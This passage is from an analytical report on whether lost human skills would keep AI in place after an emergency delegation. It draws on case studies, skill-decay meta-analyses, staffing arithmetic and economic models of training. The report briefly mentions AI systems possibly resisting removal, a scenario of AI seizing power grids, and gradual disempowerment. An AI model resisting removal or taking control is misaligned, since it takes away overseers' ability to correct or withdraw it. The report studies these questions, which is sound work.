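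| Norsk Hydro | Unknown | Hand operation of some machines, some manual controls | Machinery, some paper manuals | Retired workers | Most extrusion units at 90% of normal output within 3 weeks; about $90 million, share due to lost skill unknown |
| Irish health service | No break from treating patients; many staff had never used paper records | Paper record-keeping | Clinical skill, older colleagues | Private hospitals | Most tasks within days, but often done less well; cost of manual work unknown |
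| Colonoscopy with AI | No complete break | Perhaps some detection in Poland, no clear loss in Norway | The rest of the examination | Doctors without AI | Nothing clear to restore in Norway; unknown in Poland |

The length of the gap is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. AccComp needed about two years after a seven-year gap, and NNSA needed about as long after a 19-year gap, counting from the opening of its new plant. The comparison is rough because accounting and warhead materials have little in common, but it suggests that recovery time depends more on what an organization still has at the end of the gap than on how long the gap was.

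The organizations also aimed for different standards. The Naval Academy restored three hours of theory. AccComp had to file reports that the tax agency would accept. The Irish hospitals tolerated slower and riskier work because they expected to get their computers back. A short recovery may only mean that an organization was trying to recover less.

The costs are the weakest part of the table. Published figures exist only for Fogbank and Hydro, and both include a lot besides relearning, such as keeping an assembly plant on standby or losing production.

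### How quickly individuals lose a skill

Psychologists have measured skill decay on many more tasks than these cases cover. In a typical experiment, people take a test after learning a task and again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles, most of them about laboratory experiments. It expressed each loss as an effect size, which is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores at what was the 16th percentile when training ended.

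The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days without practice, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.39 after three to six months, 1.03 after six to twelve months and 1.27 after more than a year. People presumably don't know more after three months than after a week, so the tasks in the short experiments must have differed from those in the longer ones. Some of the studies, for example, had people memorize nonsense syllables, which probably fade unusually fast.

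The figure for more than a year comes from only three results. The article's summary rounds it up to 1.4, which means that the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done at the end of training. The article's discussion wrongly describes this as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound minor.

Performance on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Casner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 747 simulator, where pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well but lost track of the route. However, Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads, so staff who still think through cases may lose less.

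People also did much worse when the second test took place in different conditions from the first, losing an average of 2.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in similar conditions. Only four results came from different conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But an organization that takes back a task after several years will nearly always have changed some of the conditions. At the benefits agency, the returning caseworkers would have new screens and amended rules.

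### A larger set of studies

Tatel's (2023) dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gathers more than 1,300 effect sizes from 457 sources, including many recent studies of medical training. It covers only skills that require physical action, such as resuscitation, inserting a breathing tube or golf putting. It estimates a rate of loss per month instead of sorting the studies into a few broad time intervals.

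Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and measures combining speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. To judge how serious these losses were, Tatel compared them with how much people had originally gained from training. The table gives the share of that gain left after a period of little or no practice.

| Months | Accuracy | Speed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
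| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | None | 12% | 16% |

Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, who supervised the dissertation, later published the work in a psychology journal. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) estimates that people lose half of what they gained after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for combined measures.

These are the best general estimates available, but they are of little use for gaps as long as AccComp's. Nearly half the intervals in the dissertation were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. Tatel left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the calculation because they would have distorted it. The estimates are also based on the assumption that skill falls by the same amount every month. If the decline slows after the first year, people would keep some skill much longer than the table suggests.

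The participants had also usually just finished training, whereas the agency's caseworkers had years of practice before they stopped. Earlier reviewers considered practice beyond mastery the most important protection against decay. Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference, but only 30 of their results had information on it, so it is still unclear whether it protects experienced staff.

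Tatel gives reasons to think the true losses are larger. Some participants probably practised during the gap without the researchers reporting it. Others may have worked more slowly to avoid mistakes, so they could appear to have kept their accuracy even if they could no longer work accurately at their old speed. In studies that measured both speed and accuracy, a large loss in one was only weakly related to a large loss in the other.

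Researchers disagree about whether speed or accuracy lasts longer. David and Brachet cite earlier work in which speed faded more. Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy faded more, with an average loss of 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for speed. Tatel's monthly rates for the two differ, but the difference could be due to chance. An agency that tests its caseworkers should therefore record both how many claims they decide and how many they get wrong.

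Occasional practice seems to slow the loss of skill. In studies where people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, accuracy fell by about 0.06 standard deviations a month less than in other studies, a large difference given that the average fall was 0.08. This gives some support for keeping a manual fallback, although the studies differed in other ways too. The decline was also slower for real-world tasks than for laboratory ones, and performance generally held up better on complex tasks than on simple ones.

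A general rate of skill decay may never be much use for a particular job. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) states in its abstract that, despite all the research, definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive".

### How much faster is relearning?

People usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Tatel traces this finding to experiments from the early twentieth century, in which people needed substantially fewer attempts to regain their old level than to reach it the first time. But neither meta-analysis gives an average for how much faster relearning is, so there is no good general ratio to apply to an organization's training budget.

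The most useful figure in the cases is the hour and a half in the air that the commercial licence holders needed to regain their instrument flying skills. Tatel cites less encouraging research on tank crews, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills. AccComp's two years can't show how long rebuilding takes, because they include both relearning and first learning.

Fast relearning also makes skill decay harder to measure. If a researcher scores somebody on ten golf putts after a year's break, any relearning during the first few putts raises the average, which then overstates how much skill the person retained. Tatel used the first attempt or the first group of attempts where possible, but many studies reported only a single score.

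The first few attempts matter most when mistakes are immediately dangerous. Somebody who gives weak chest compressions for even a minute may lose the patient. Organizations can avoid this danger if they can keep the automated system running while staff practise. The agency's caseworkers, for example, could make their early mistakes on old claims that had already been settled.

An agency could measure how much practice its caseworkers need to relearn a skill. For example, a caseworker who originally needed 100 practice claims to reach the required standard and now needs 30 has relearned the skill with 70 percent less practice. If the agency repeated the test with a few caseworkers every year, it would know how much retraining to budget for and whether that amount was growing.

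### Staff, equipment and rules

Organizations usually lose capacity fastest when their staff's skills decay, but this loss is also one of the easiest to repair. Losing the staff themselves takes longer and does more lasting damage.

As an illustration, suppose an organization has 100 trained people when it hands over a task. Each year 12 percent of those who remain leave, and it trains no replacements. The number left after $t$ years is

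$$N_t = 100 \times 0.88^t$$

About 53 people remain after five years and 28 after ten. If the task needs 40, the organization can no longer staff it after about seven years.

How long the organization has enough people depends heavily on how fast they leave. At 5 percent a year, it would have enough for nearly 18 years. The benefits agency lost 240 of its 300 caseworkers in five years, or about 28 percent a year. At that rate, a staff of 100 would fall below the 40 it needs in under three years.

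This calculation assumes that everyone who stays can still do the task. Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 met the required standard when they finished training, and that accuracy then falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or 1.92 over two years. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 39 percent of the 77 people who remain after two years, or 30 people, would still meet the standard, which is already too few.

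Tatel's rate comes from people who had recently learned physical skills, so it may badly exaggerate the loss among experienced office staff. But the illustration still shows how the two kinds of loss combine. A refresher course could bring most of the other 47 people back up to standard, but it can't replace the 23 who have left. This organization needs refresher courses within two years, and after seven years it no longer has enough people to send on them.

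An organization could still train newcomers if it had somebody to teach them. Organizations usually have few instructors, so how long the last one stays is partly luck. If there are three, and each has the same 12 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one remains is 89 percent after five years and 62 percent after ten. Instructors may instead leave at about the same time, because people of similar age tend to retire together. At AccComp, one departure left nobody to teach newcomers.

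Managers' decisions determine whether equipment lasts for decades or is gone in a day. The Naval Academy kept its sextants, while the government dismantled the Fogbank plant and Hydro removed manual controls. Each decision also affected whether people could take the task back, even if the managers saw it only as a question of storage or maintenance.

Skills also lose value when the rules change. If a legislature rewrites a random tenth of the rules each year, only 59 percent remain unchanged after five years. A navigator trained in 1998 could use the same method in 2015 with a new almanac, but an accountant who last handled fixed assets in 2008 came back in 2015 to seven years of tax law changes.

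### What made recovery easier

The Navy had a complete written method, while Fogbank's records were poor and contained no warning about the impurity. AccComp was in between. It had the tax law in writing, but its accountants had to use old examples to work out how to apply it, so a written rule is less helpful than a written method.

Rebuilding was faster and cheaper when the equipment was simple. The Navy needed sextants, and AccComp needed little more than Excel. But NNSA had to build a plant, which opened late, and the Irish radiotherapy department could not treat anyone until it had computers again.

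Nearly every organization that recovered could also turn to people outside it who had the skills it needed. Kings Point shared teaching materials with the Naval Academy, while AccComp's consultants and Ireland's private hospitals did the work themselves, which gave the organizations they helped more time to recover. NNSA had almost nobody to ask, because the government had been the only producer of Fogbank. An organization that does something unusual can't expect to find its skills elsewhere, however much it is willing to pay.

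It also mattered whether anyone had noticed the loss. The Navy knew it had stopped teaching celestial navigation and could choose when to start again. AccComp found out only after outsiders complained. But awareness helps only if managers act on it, and NNSA put off some of the work despite knowing the risk.

These cases are too few to rank the conditions. The Navy met all four, while Fogbank met only one, in that NNSA knew about the loss. AccComp had simple equipment and outside help but still took about two years, which suggests that those two conditions are not enough for a quick recovery when staff have little experience of the work. The cases may also be unrepresentative, since organizations have little reason to publicize a recovery that failed or one that went smoothly.

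The benefits agency has the advantage of simple equipment, but its handbook is out of date, the neighbouring agencies may have automated too, and it has never tested its caseworkers without the AI system. It could improve its position cheaply by keeping in touch with caseworkers who leave, updating the handbook whenever the law changes, and having a few of its remaining experts decide some claims by hand each month. Starting in the first year would cost little more than starting in the fifth, and many more of the people who know the work would still be there.

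## Whether skill loss would keep AI in place after an emergency

After people hand a task to AI in an emergency, lost skill could delay taking it back, make taking it back too costly to attempt, or make it impossible. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Delay, cost and impossibility

An organization that wants a function back will face a delay if its staff are merely out of practice or too few. This claim is well supported, since AccComp and NNSA both needed about two years. But a delay doesn't make a delegation permanent if the organization keeps working on the recovery.

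The claim about cost holds only if managers believe that rebuilding would cost more than it is worth to have people do the task. Lost skill must also account for enough of that cost to change their decision, because employing people is expensive even if they have forgotten nothing. The claim is hard to test because the Navy, AccComp and NNSA all went ahead with rebuilding, and an organization that decides against it because of the cost leaves no recovery to study.

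Skill loss makes it impossible to take back a function only if nobody inside or outside the organization can do the task or teach it, and records and experiments cannot fill the gap in any useful time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similarly demanding test to whole societies, defining people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence over what AI does and will never have a realistic way to restore it. The paper also notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules.

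A government can have the authority to end a delegation and still be unable to manage without the AI system. In the benefits example, the new government could order the agency to switch its system off tomorrow, but almost nobody would be ready to decide the claims.

### Three months or five years

The benefits agency loses about 28 percent of its original caseworkers a year, so the training it needs depends heavily on how long the delegation lasts. Suppose a former caseworker needs a two-week refresher course and a newcomer needs 26 weeks of training. The table shows what the agency would need to get back to 300 caseworkers.

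| Length of delegation | Original caseworkers left | Newcomers to train | Training in person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 277 | 23 | 1,150 |
| 1 year | 217 | 83 | 2,600 |
| 3 years | 114 | 186 | 5,100 |
| 5 years | 60 | 240 | 6,400 |

After three months, the agency mostly needs refresher courses, but after five years it needs more than five times as much training, nearly all of it for newcomers.

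The agency would have had to do much of this training anyway. If it had never delegated the work, it would have replaced about 83 caseworkers every year, or more than 400 over five years. Delegation let it skip that training, but it then has to train 240 newcomers all at once. The teaching is also harder to arrange. After one year there are more than two experienced caseworkers for every newcomer, but after five years there are four newcomers for every experienced caseworker, and the experienced ones are out of practice.

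The figures also suggest why an organization might keep renewing a temporary arrangement. The first year of delay adds about 2,000 person-weeks of training, but the fifth adds only about 550 because fewer caseworkers are left to lose. A director who compares acting now with waiting another year will find the case for acting weaker at each review, except when the last person who can teach is about to leave. The table does not account for that loss.

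Keeping caseworkers on to approve the AI system's decisions might not prevent skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. An agency could keep all 300 caseworkers this way and still find that few could decide a claim alone.

Even brief reliance on AI can lower people's performance once it is withdrawn. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomized trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. After losing the assistant, people solved 57 percent of the problems on the fraction test, compared with 73 percent for those who never had it. They also gave up on more problems, so part of the difference may be lost persistence, which a caseworker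 could probably recover much faster than lost knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether practicing less when using AI causes lasting skill loss, and for which people and tasks.

### Work that people never did

Sometimes an organization gives AI a task that no human staff could ever have done as quickly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) discusses military examples. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI speeds up war, so commanders need more AI to keep up. In their fictional scenario, military leaders reluctantly let AI systems retaliate automatically because people would respond too slowly. The leaders would prefer all countries to automate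 less, but they don't trust their adversaries to do so.

In that scenario, AI stays in place because even officers in perfect practice would be too slow, not because skills have been lost. Training more officers would not help, so to end the delegation the countries would have to change the task itself, for example by agreeing on weapons and procedures that leave people time to decide.

A task can also grow until there is too much of it for people to do. Suppose the benefits agency's AI system starts rechecking all 200,000 recipients every week, which caseworkers never did. If each check takes a person half an hour, the agency would need 2,500 full-time staff for the checks alone. It could still return new claims to its caseworkers and check a small sample of existing ones, as it might have done before. But by then the public may see weekly checks as normal, and a government that dropped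 them would be accused of tolerating fraud.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reproduces a scenario in which AI systems take control of power grids, countries remove AI from their critical infrastructure, and public services get worse, which adds to the unrest. The services might get worse because staff have forgotten how to run them, or because AI had been running them in a way people never could. A government could prepare for the first problem by keeping operators in practice, but for the second it would need a simpler way of running the services that people could manage.

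### Gradual disempowerment and enfeeblement

Some writers on AI risk extend the worry from single organizations to whole societies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people who hand over more and more work to AI will lose the know-how to maintain their civilization. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes his image of humans as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

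Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. In their scenario, people hand functions to AI for convenience as society becomes faster and more complex. AI adds to the complexity, and the only workable response may then be to rely on it even more. People have less reason to learn anything difficult, and eventually nobody understands how things work well enough to take the functions back. This resembles the feedback loops that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew for AccComp, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a possibility and do not measure any part of it.

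Organizations can spread the loss of skill to people who never chose to use AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the examples of hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and legal decisions. When institutions automate these, individuals lose the employees who used to exercise judgement on their behalf. It also argues that the decline in skill becomes self-reinforcing beyond certain thresholds. Nobody seems to have estimated these thresholds, so it is hard to say whether any organization has come close to one.

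*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the concern that weakened institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies they had inherited. It proposes tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and similar abilities so that people would notice a widespread decline. Such measures would be useful, but they would miss most of the losses at AccComp, whose accountants could presumably have passed a numeracy test at any time during the seven years they relied on FAMSyst.

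Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat lost skill as only one part of a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work instead, that second reason disappears. A state that taxes AI profits rather than wages, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Organizations that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", even if every step is gradual.

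They argue that skills can be lost through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training workers for it and students stop choosing it, which makes AI more necessary. So the supply of skilled people can start to shrink before anyone delegates the task to AI. A student who hears that AI will soon decide benefit claims has little reason to become a caseworker, even if the agency hasn't yet bought a system.

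Most of this argument would hold even if nobody forgot a skill, because a company with perfectly trained staff would still lose customers to a cheaper automated rival. The recoveries at AccComp and in the Navy therefore don't count for much against it. But the argument also provides little evidence that lost skill would keep AI in place, since it depends mostly on competition.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken if AI stopped improving while it was still worse than people at many jobs. Skill loss depends less on further progress, because the agency's caseworkers would keep leaving and forgetting their skills even if their AI system never improved.

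The paper on care and enfeeblement argues that the main danger is instead a loss of engagement with the world and with each other, including the ability to work out what matters and commit to it. If so, people might stop wanting to take the function back before they lost the ability to do so. AccComp's accountants, who wanted their software back, are a small example.

### AI might stay because it is cheaper

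AI can stay in place after an emergency for reasons unrelated to skill loss. Vendors may lobby to keep their contracts, and some researchers worry that AI systems could resist removal. The most ordinary reason is that the AI does the job better or for less money.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive what they call the irreversibility of automation from cost alone. In their model, each worker or AI system has a risk-adjusted cost

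$$\tilde{C} = C + \lambda R$$

where $C$ is the direct cost, $R$ is the risk from things such as errors, legal trouble and damage to reputation, and $\lambda$ is how much weight the organization gives to risk. The organization assigns the task to whichever has the lowest total. Now suppose the human total stays the same and the AI total never rises. Once AI has become cheaper it will always be cheaper, so the organization never goes back.

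The result follows directly from these assumptions. It also assumes that switching costs are negligible, so the organization could return the task to people at any time for almost nothing. The organization therefore keeps AI by choice, and would do so even if every former employee remained fully skilled. Banerjee and Singh say that the irreversibility is "not absolute" and would end if AI became riskier, regulators imposed new limits or people improved their skills. They also list larger switching costs as a way it could end, but a cost of switching back would normally help to keep AI in place.

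In the model, lost skill can raise the level of harm an organization will put up with before it stops using AI, even if lost skill wasn't the original reason for keeping it. Suppose a claim costs €30 in total, including risk, if a practised caseworker decides it and €10 if the AI system does. A scandal then raises the AI system's risk, which brings its total to €35. An agency with practised caseworkers would switch back. But if its caseworkers were out of practice and would cost €45 a claim until they had relearned the work, an agency that looked only at this year's budget would keep the AI system.

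A related objection is that many lost skills are not worth having. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that losing a skill is harmless if the AI is reliable and people rarely need the skill for anything important. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that workers who lose a technical skill may gain in judgement and self-reflection if their organization encourages it, but warns that one narrow skill may suffer most because people always delegate it first. The objection has less force for an emergency delegation, because the organization has already said that it wants people to do the task again. If it later changes its mind, it should say so openly, rather than leave the task to the AI just because it lacks trained staff.

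### A scoring system that assumes irreversibility

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, try to include lost skill in the decision to automate. They score each role from 0 to 1 on four risks, including the loss of tacit knowledge, and recommend keeping the human role if the score for that loss reaches 0.70. They consider lost tacit knowledge effectively irreversible, but think lost manual fallbacks can be recovered at high cost.

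They do not test this distinction. The tacit knowledge score is 40 percent how hard the knowledge is to write down, 30 percent how irreversible its loss would be and 30 percent how critical it is. The user enters the value for irreversibility, and the weights come from discussions among the laboratory's own experts. AccComp's accountants rebuilt a good deal of tacit knowledge, so "irreversible" is probably too strong as a general rule.

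The system also projects each score into the future, adding 0.03 a year to the tacit knowledge score because knowledge fades while AI handles the routine cases. In the paper's example, a senior role scores 0.56, which would pass today. After five years the score would be 0.71, and the system would recommend keeping the human role. By then, an organization that had automated the role in the first year would have no human role to keep. The projection is therefore useful only if the organization acts on it at the start, for instance by keeping a few people in practice until the review.

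Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also warn about what they call automation debt, which builds up when an organization automates a process one harmless step at a time. Their system issues a warning when AI does at least 80 percent of a process, measured by working time, unless a regulator requires human involvement at any point. This exception seems too generous. A rule requiring someone to sign the final letter on a claim would cancel the warning, but it would not keep anyone in practice at deciding claims.

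### When a firm pays to keep people skilled

An organization could avoid most of these problems by paying people to stay in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models mathematically when a profit-seeking firm would do this. In the model, the firm uses AI for a task over two periods. The AI is better than the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails, and the worker then has to do the task alone.

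In each period, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. This level of engagement, $h$, runs from 0, where the firm leaves everything to the AI, to 1. While the AI functions, the output is

$$\alpha + \delta h (s - \alpha)$$

Here $s$ is the worker's skill, measured as the share of a standard workload the worker completes correctly without help. $\alpha$ is the AI's capability on the same scale, and $\delta$ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. Since $s$ is smaller than $\alpha$, involving the worker lowers output. When the AI fails, output is $s$.

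Engagement also changes the worker's skill. In the next period it will be

$$s + (1-\pi)\,[\,h(\phi\pi + \gamma) - \gamma\,]\,(\alpha - s)$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the AI fails, $\phi$ is how quickly the worker learns and $\gamma$ is how quickly skill fades. A worker whom the firm leaves out completely gets worse. Skill stays level when $h$ equals $\gamma/(\phi\pi+\gamma)$, which rises as the AI becomes more reliable. With the values from one of the paper's examples ($\phi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$), the worker needs an engagement level of 0.57 to stay level if the AI fails 45 percent of the time. The level is 0.86 if it fails 10 percent of the time and 0.98 if it fails 1 percent of the time. This is Bainbridge's irony in numerical form, because failures are the worker's chance to practise alone.

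In the last period, the firm has no future to prepare for, so it leaves everything to the AI. In the first period, it may pay to build skill for later. It aims for a target skill $s^*$ that satisfies

$$W'(s^*) = \lambda R\,\pi_2 - \frac{\lambda R\,\delta}{\beta(\phi\pi_1 + \gamma)}$$

The left side is the extra wage the firm must pay for slightly more skill. On the right, $\lambda R$ is the revenue from a full workload, where $\lambda$ is now the number of tasks and $R$ is the revenue from each. The first term is what extra skill will earn when the AI fails in the second period, and the second term is the output the firm gives up now to build that skill. The discount factor $\beta$ reflects how much the firm values future money. The firm spends most on its least skilled workers, because they learn most from being involved and are cheapest to bring up to the target. It spends nothing on workers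 who will stay above the target anyway.

Both terms on the right grow in proportion to revenue. If the AI is reliable enough, the right side is negative and the firm trains nobody, however valuable the work is. With the values from the same example, and the same failure rate in both periods, this happens whenever the AI fails less than about 14 percent of the time. Nobody has measured these values for a real firm, so the 14 percent figure is only an illustration. The model counts a failure only as lost revenue. A hospital that misses a cancer does much more harm than that, and would train more people if it had to pay for the harm.

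In this version of the model, the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI isn't functioning. Greater reliability therefore gives the firm less reason to maintain that skill, but greater capability makes no difference.

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm, and let workers choose between the two. Both pay the same wages, so workers prefer the job that will teach them more. This gives each firm a new reason to involve its workers, which is to attract them. It has several effects:

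- The firms may now invest most in skilled workers just below the AI's level, who lose the firm less output and gain more from extra skill.
- More capable AI raises engagement, because the model assumes that workers learn more when the AI is further ahead of them.
- More reliable AI can raise or lower engagement. In one example, engagement is highest when the AI fails about half the time.
- If workers care little about what a job teaches them, the firms invest less than a single firm would, since a worker can take the skill to the competitor.

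One firm may also leave the training to the other. In one of the paper's examples, one firm involves its workers fully, the other doesn't involve its workers at all, and workers later move between them. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the firm that did the training.

The benefits agency may be the only local employer of claims caseworkers, so it has little need to compete for them. It would maintain skill only as a fallback, and would have less reason to as its AI system became more reliable. The model doesn't include a government reversing its decision to delegate, but the agency could treat a reversal as another way for the AI to become unavailable. A director who thought a reversal unlikely would still spend nothing on training, so a legislature that wants to be able to end the delegation probably has to fund practice separately or require it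 by law as aviation regulators do.

The competition for workers also depends on employers continuing to pay for what people can do without AI. Singh and colleagues assume a fixed relationship between skill and wages. If most employers had AI that rarely failed, they might stop paying extra for unaided skill, and workers would have less reason to look for jobs that taught it.

### Could AI teach the lost skill?

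An organization that has lost its instructors might ask the AI system to train their successors. The system could explain its decisions, produce practice cases and correct trainees' answers at any hour. This could remove the shortage of teachers that makes a five-year delegation much harder to end than a short one.

Retraining would have to make learners do the work themselves. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems. After the researchers withdrew the tutor, these students scored below classmates who had never used it.

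The larger difficulty is that the agency would be training caseworkers with the system it wants to replace. This hardly matters if the government wants caseworkers back because it prefers human decisions or the licence is too expensive. But if it no longer trusts the AI system's decisions, it can't trust the system to train people to make them. Frimpong points out that an AI system's classifications also enter an organization's records and stay there after the system is removed. Caseworkers who learned from the last five years of decisions could reproduce the system's mistakes without ever using it. He suggests that staff may keep using a withdrawn system's categories as informal best practice. His example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but he acknowledges that nobody has documented its later effect on recruiters.

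The agency could reduce this risk by keeping a set of claims that people decided before the delegation, with their reasons, and checking what the AI teaches against it. The agency could also use another company's system, although that system might have the same faults if both rely on the same underlying model.

### If everyone automates at once

Organizations have recovered lost functions before, which is the most direct objection to the claim that recovery is impossible. But they often relied on outsiders who still did the work, and those outsiders were available only because other organizations had not automated the same task at the same time.

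Agencies that automate can ask for help from those that still use caseworkers, but an emergency could remove that protection. Suppose ten benefits agencies each have a 70 percent chance of handing their claims to AI. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one keeps using caseworkers is 97 percent. If a recession hits them all and they all follow the same advice, either all ten automate or none does, and the chance that at least one keeps using caseworkers falls to 30 percent. The expected number of agencies that automate is seven in both cases, but in the second there is usually no agency left to ask for help.

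Agencies that have lost the skill might also all need help at the same time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many organizations depend on a few AI models and a single fault affects them all. An agency that still had the skill could lend instructors to one neighbour, but not to nine in the same week.

A few experienced people can rebuild a workforce if there is time. Suppose 20 experienced caseworkers each train five people a year, and after that year every new caseworker can train five more. There would be 120 caseworkers after one year, 720 after two and 4,320 after three. Real newcomers would take longer to become good teachers, but the calculation suggests that even a severe shortage would usually delay recovery rather than prevent it. Recovery would be impossible only if almost no experienced people remained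 and the records were too poor for others to relearn the work from them. Simultaneous automation makes that more likely, especially if it lasts until the last experienced people have retired.

There is little evidence on how far skill loss has gone. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are managers' impressions, and managers may not notice the loss while the AI works, or may blame AI for weaknesses that were there before.

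Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system which allocates work between people and AI should sometimes give people tasks that AI would do more efficiently, to maintain their skills. Each organization has a reason to leave this to others, as in the model with two firms. The ten agencies could avoid the problem by sharing the cost of one office that still decides claims by hand and trains a few caseworkers from the other agencies every year. They would have to set it up before the next recession and keep it open during the emergency, because an office that closed to save money would be no use afterwards.
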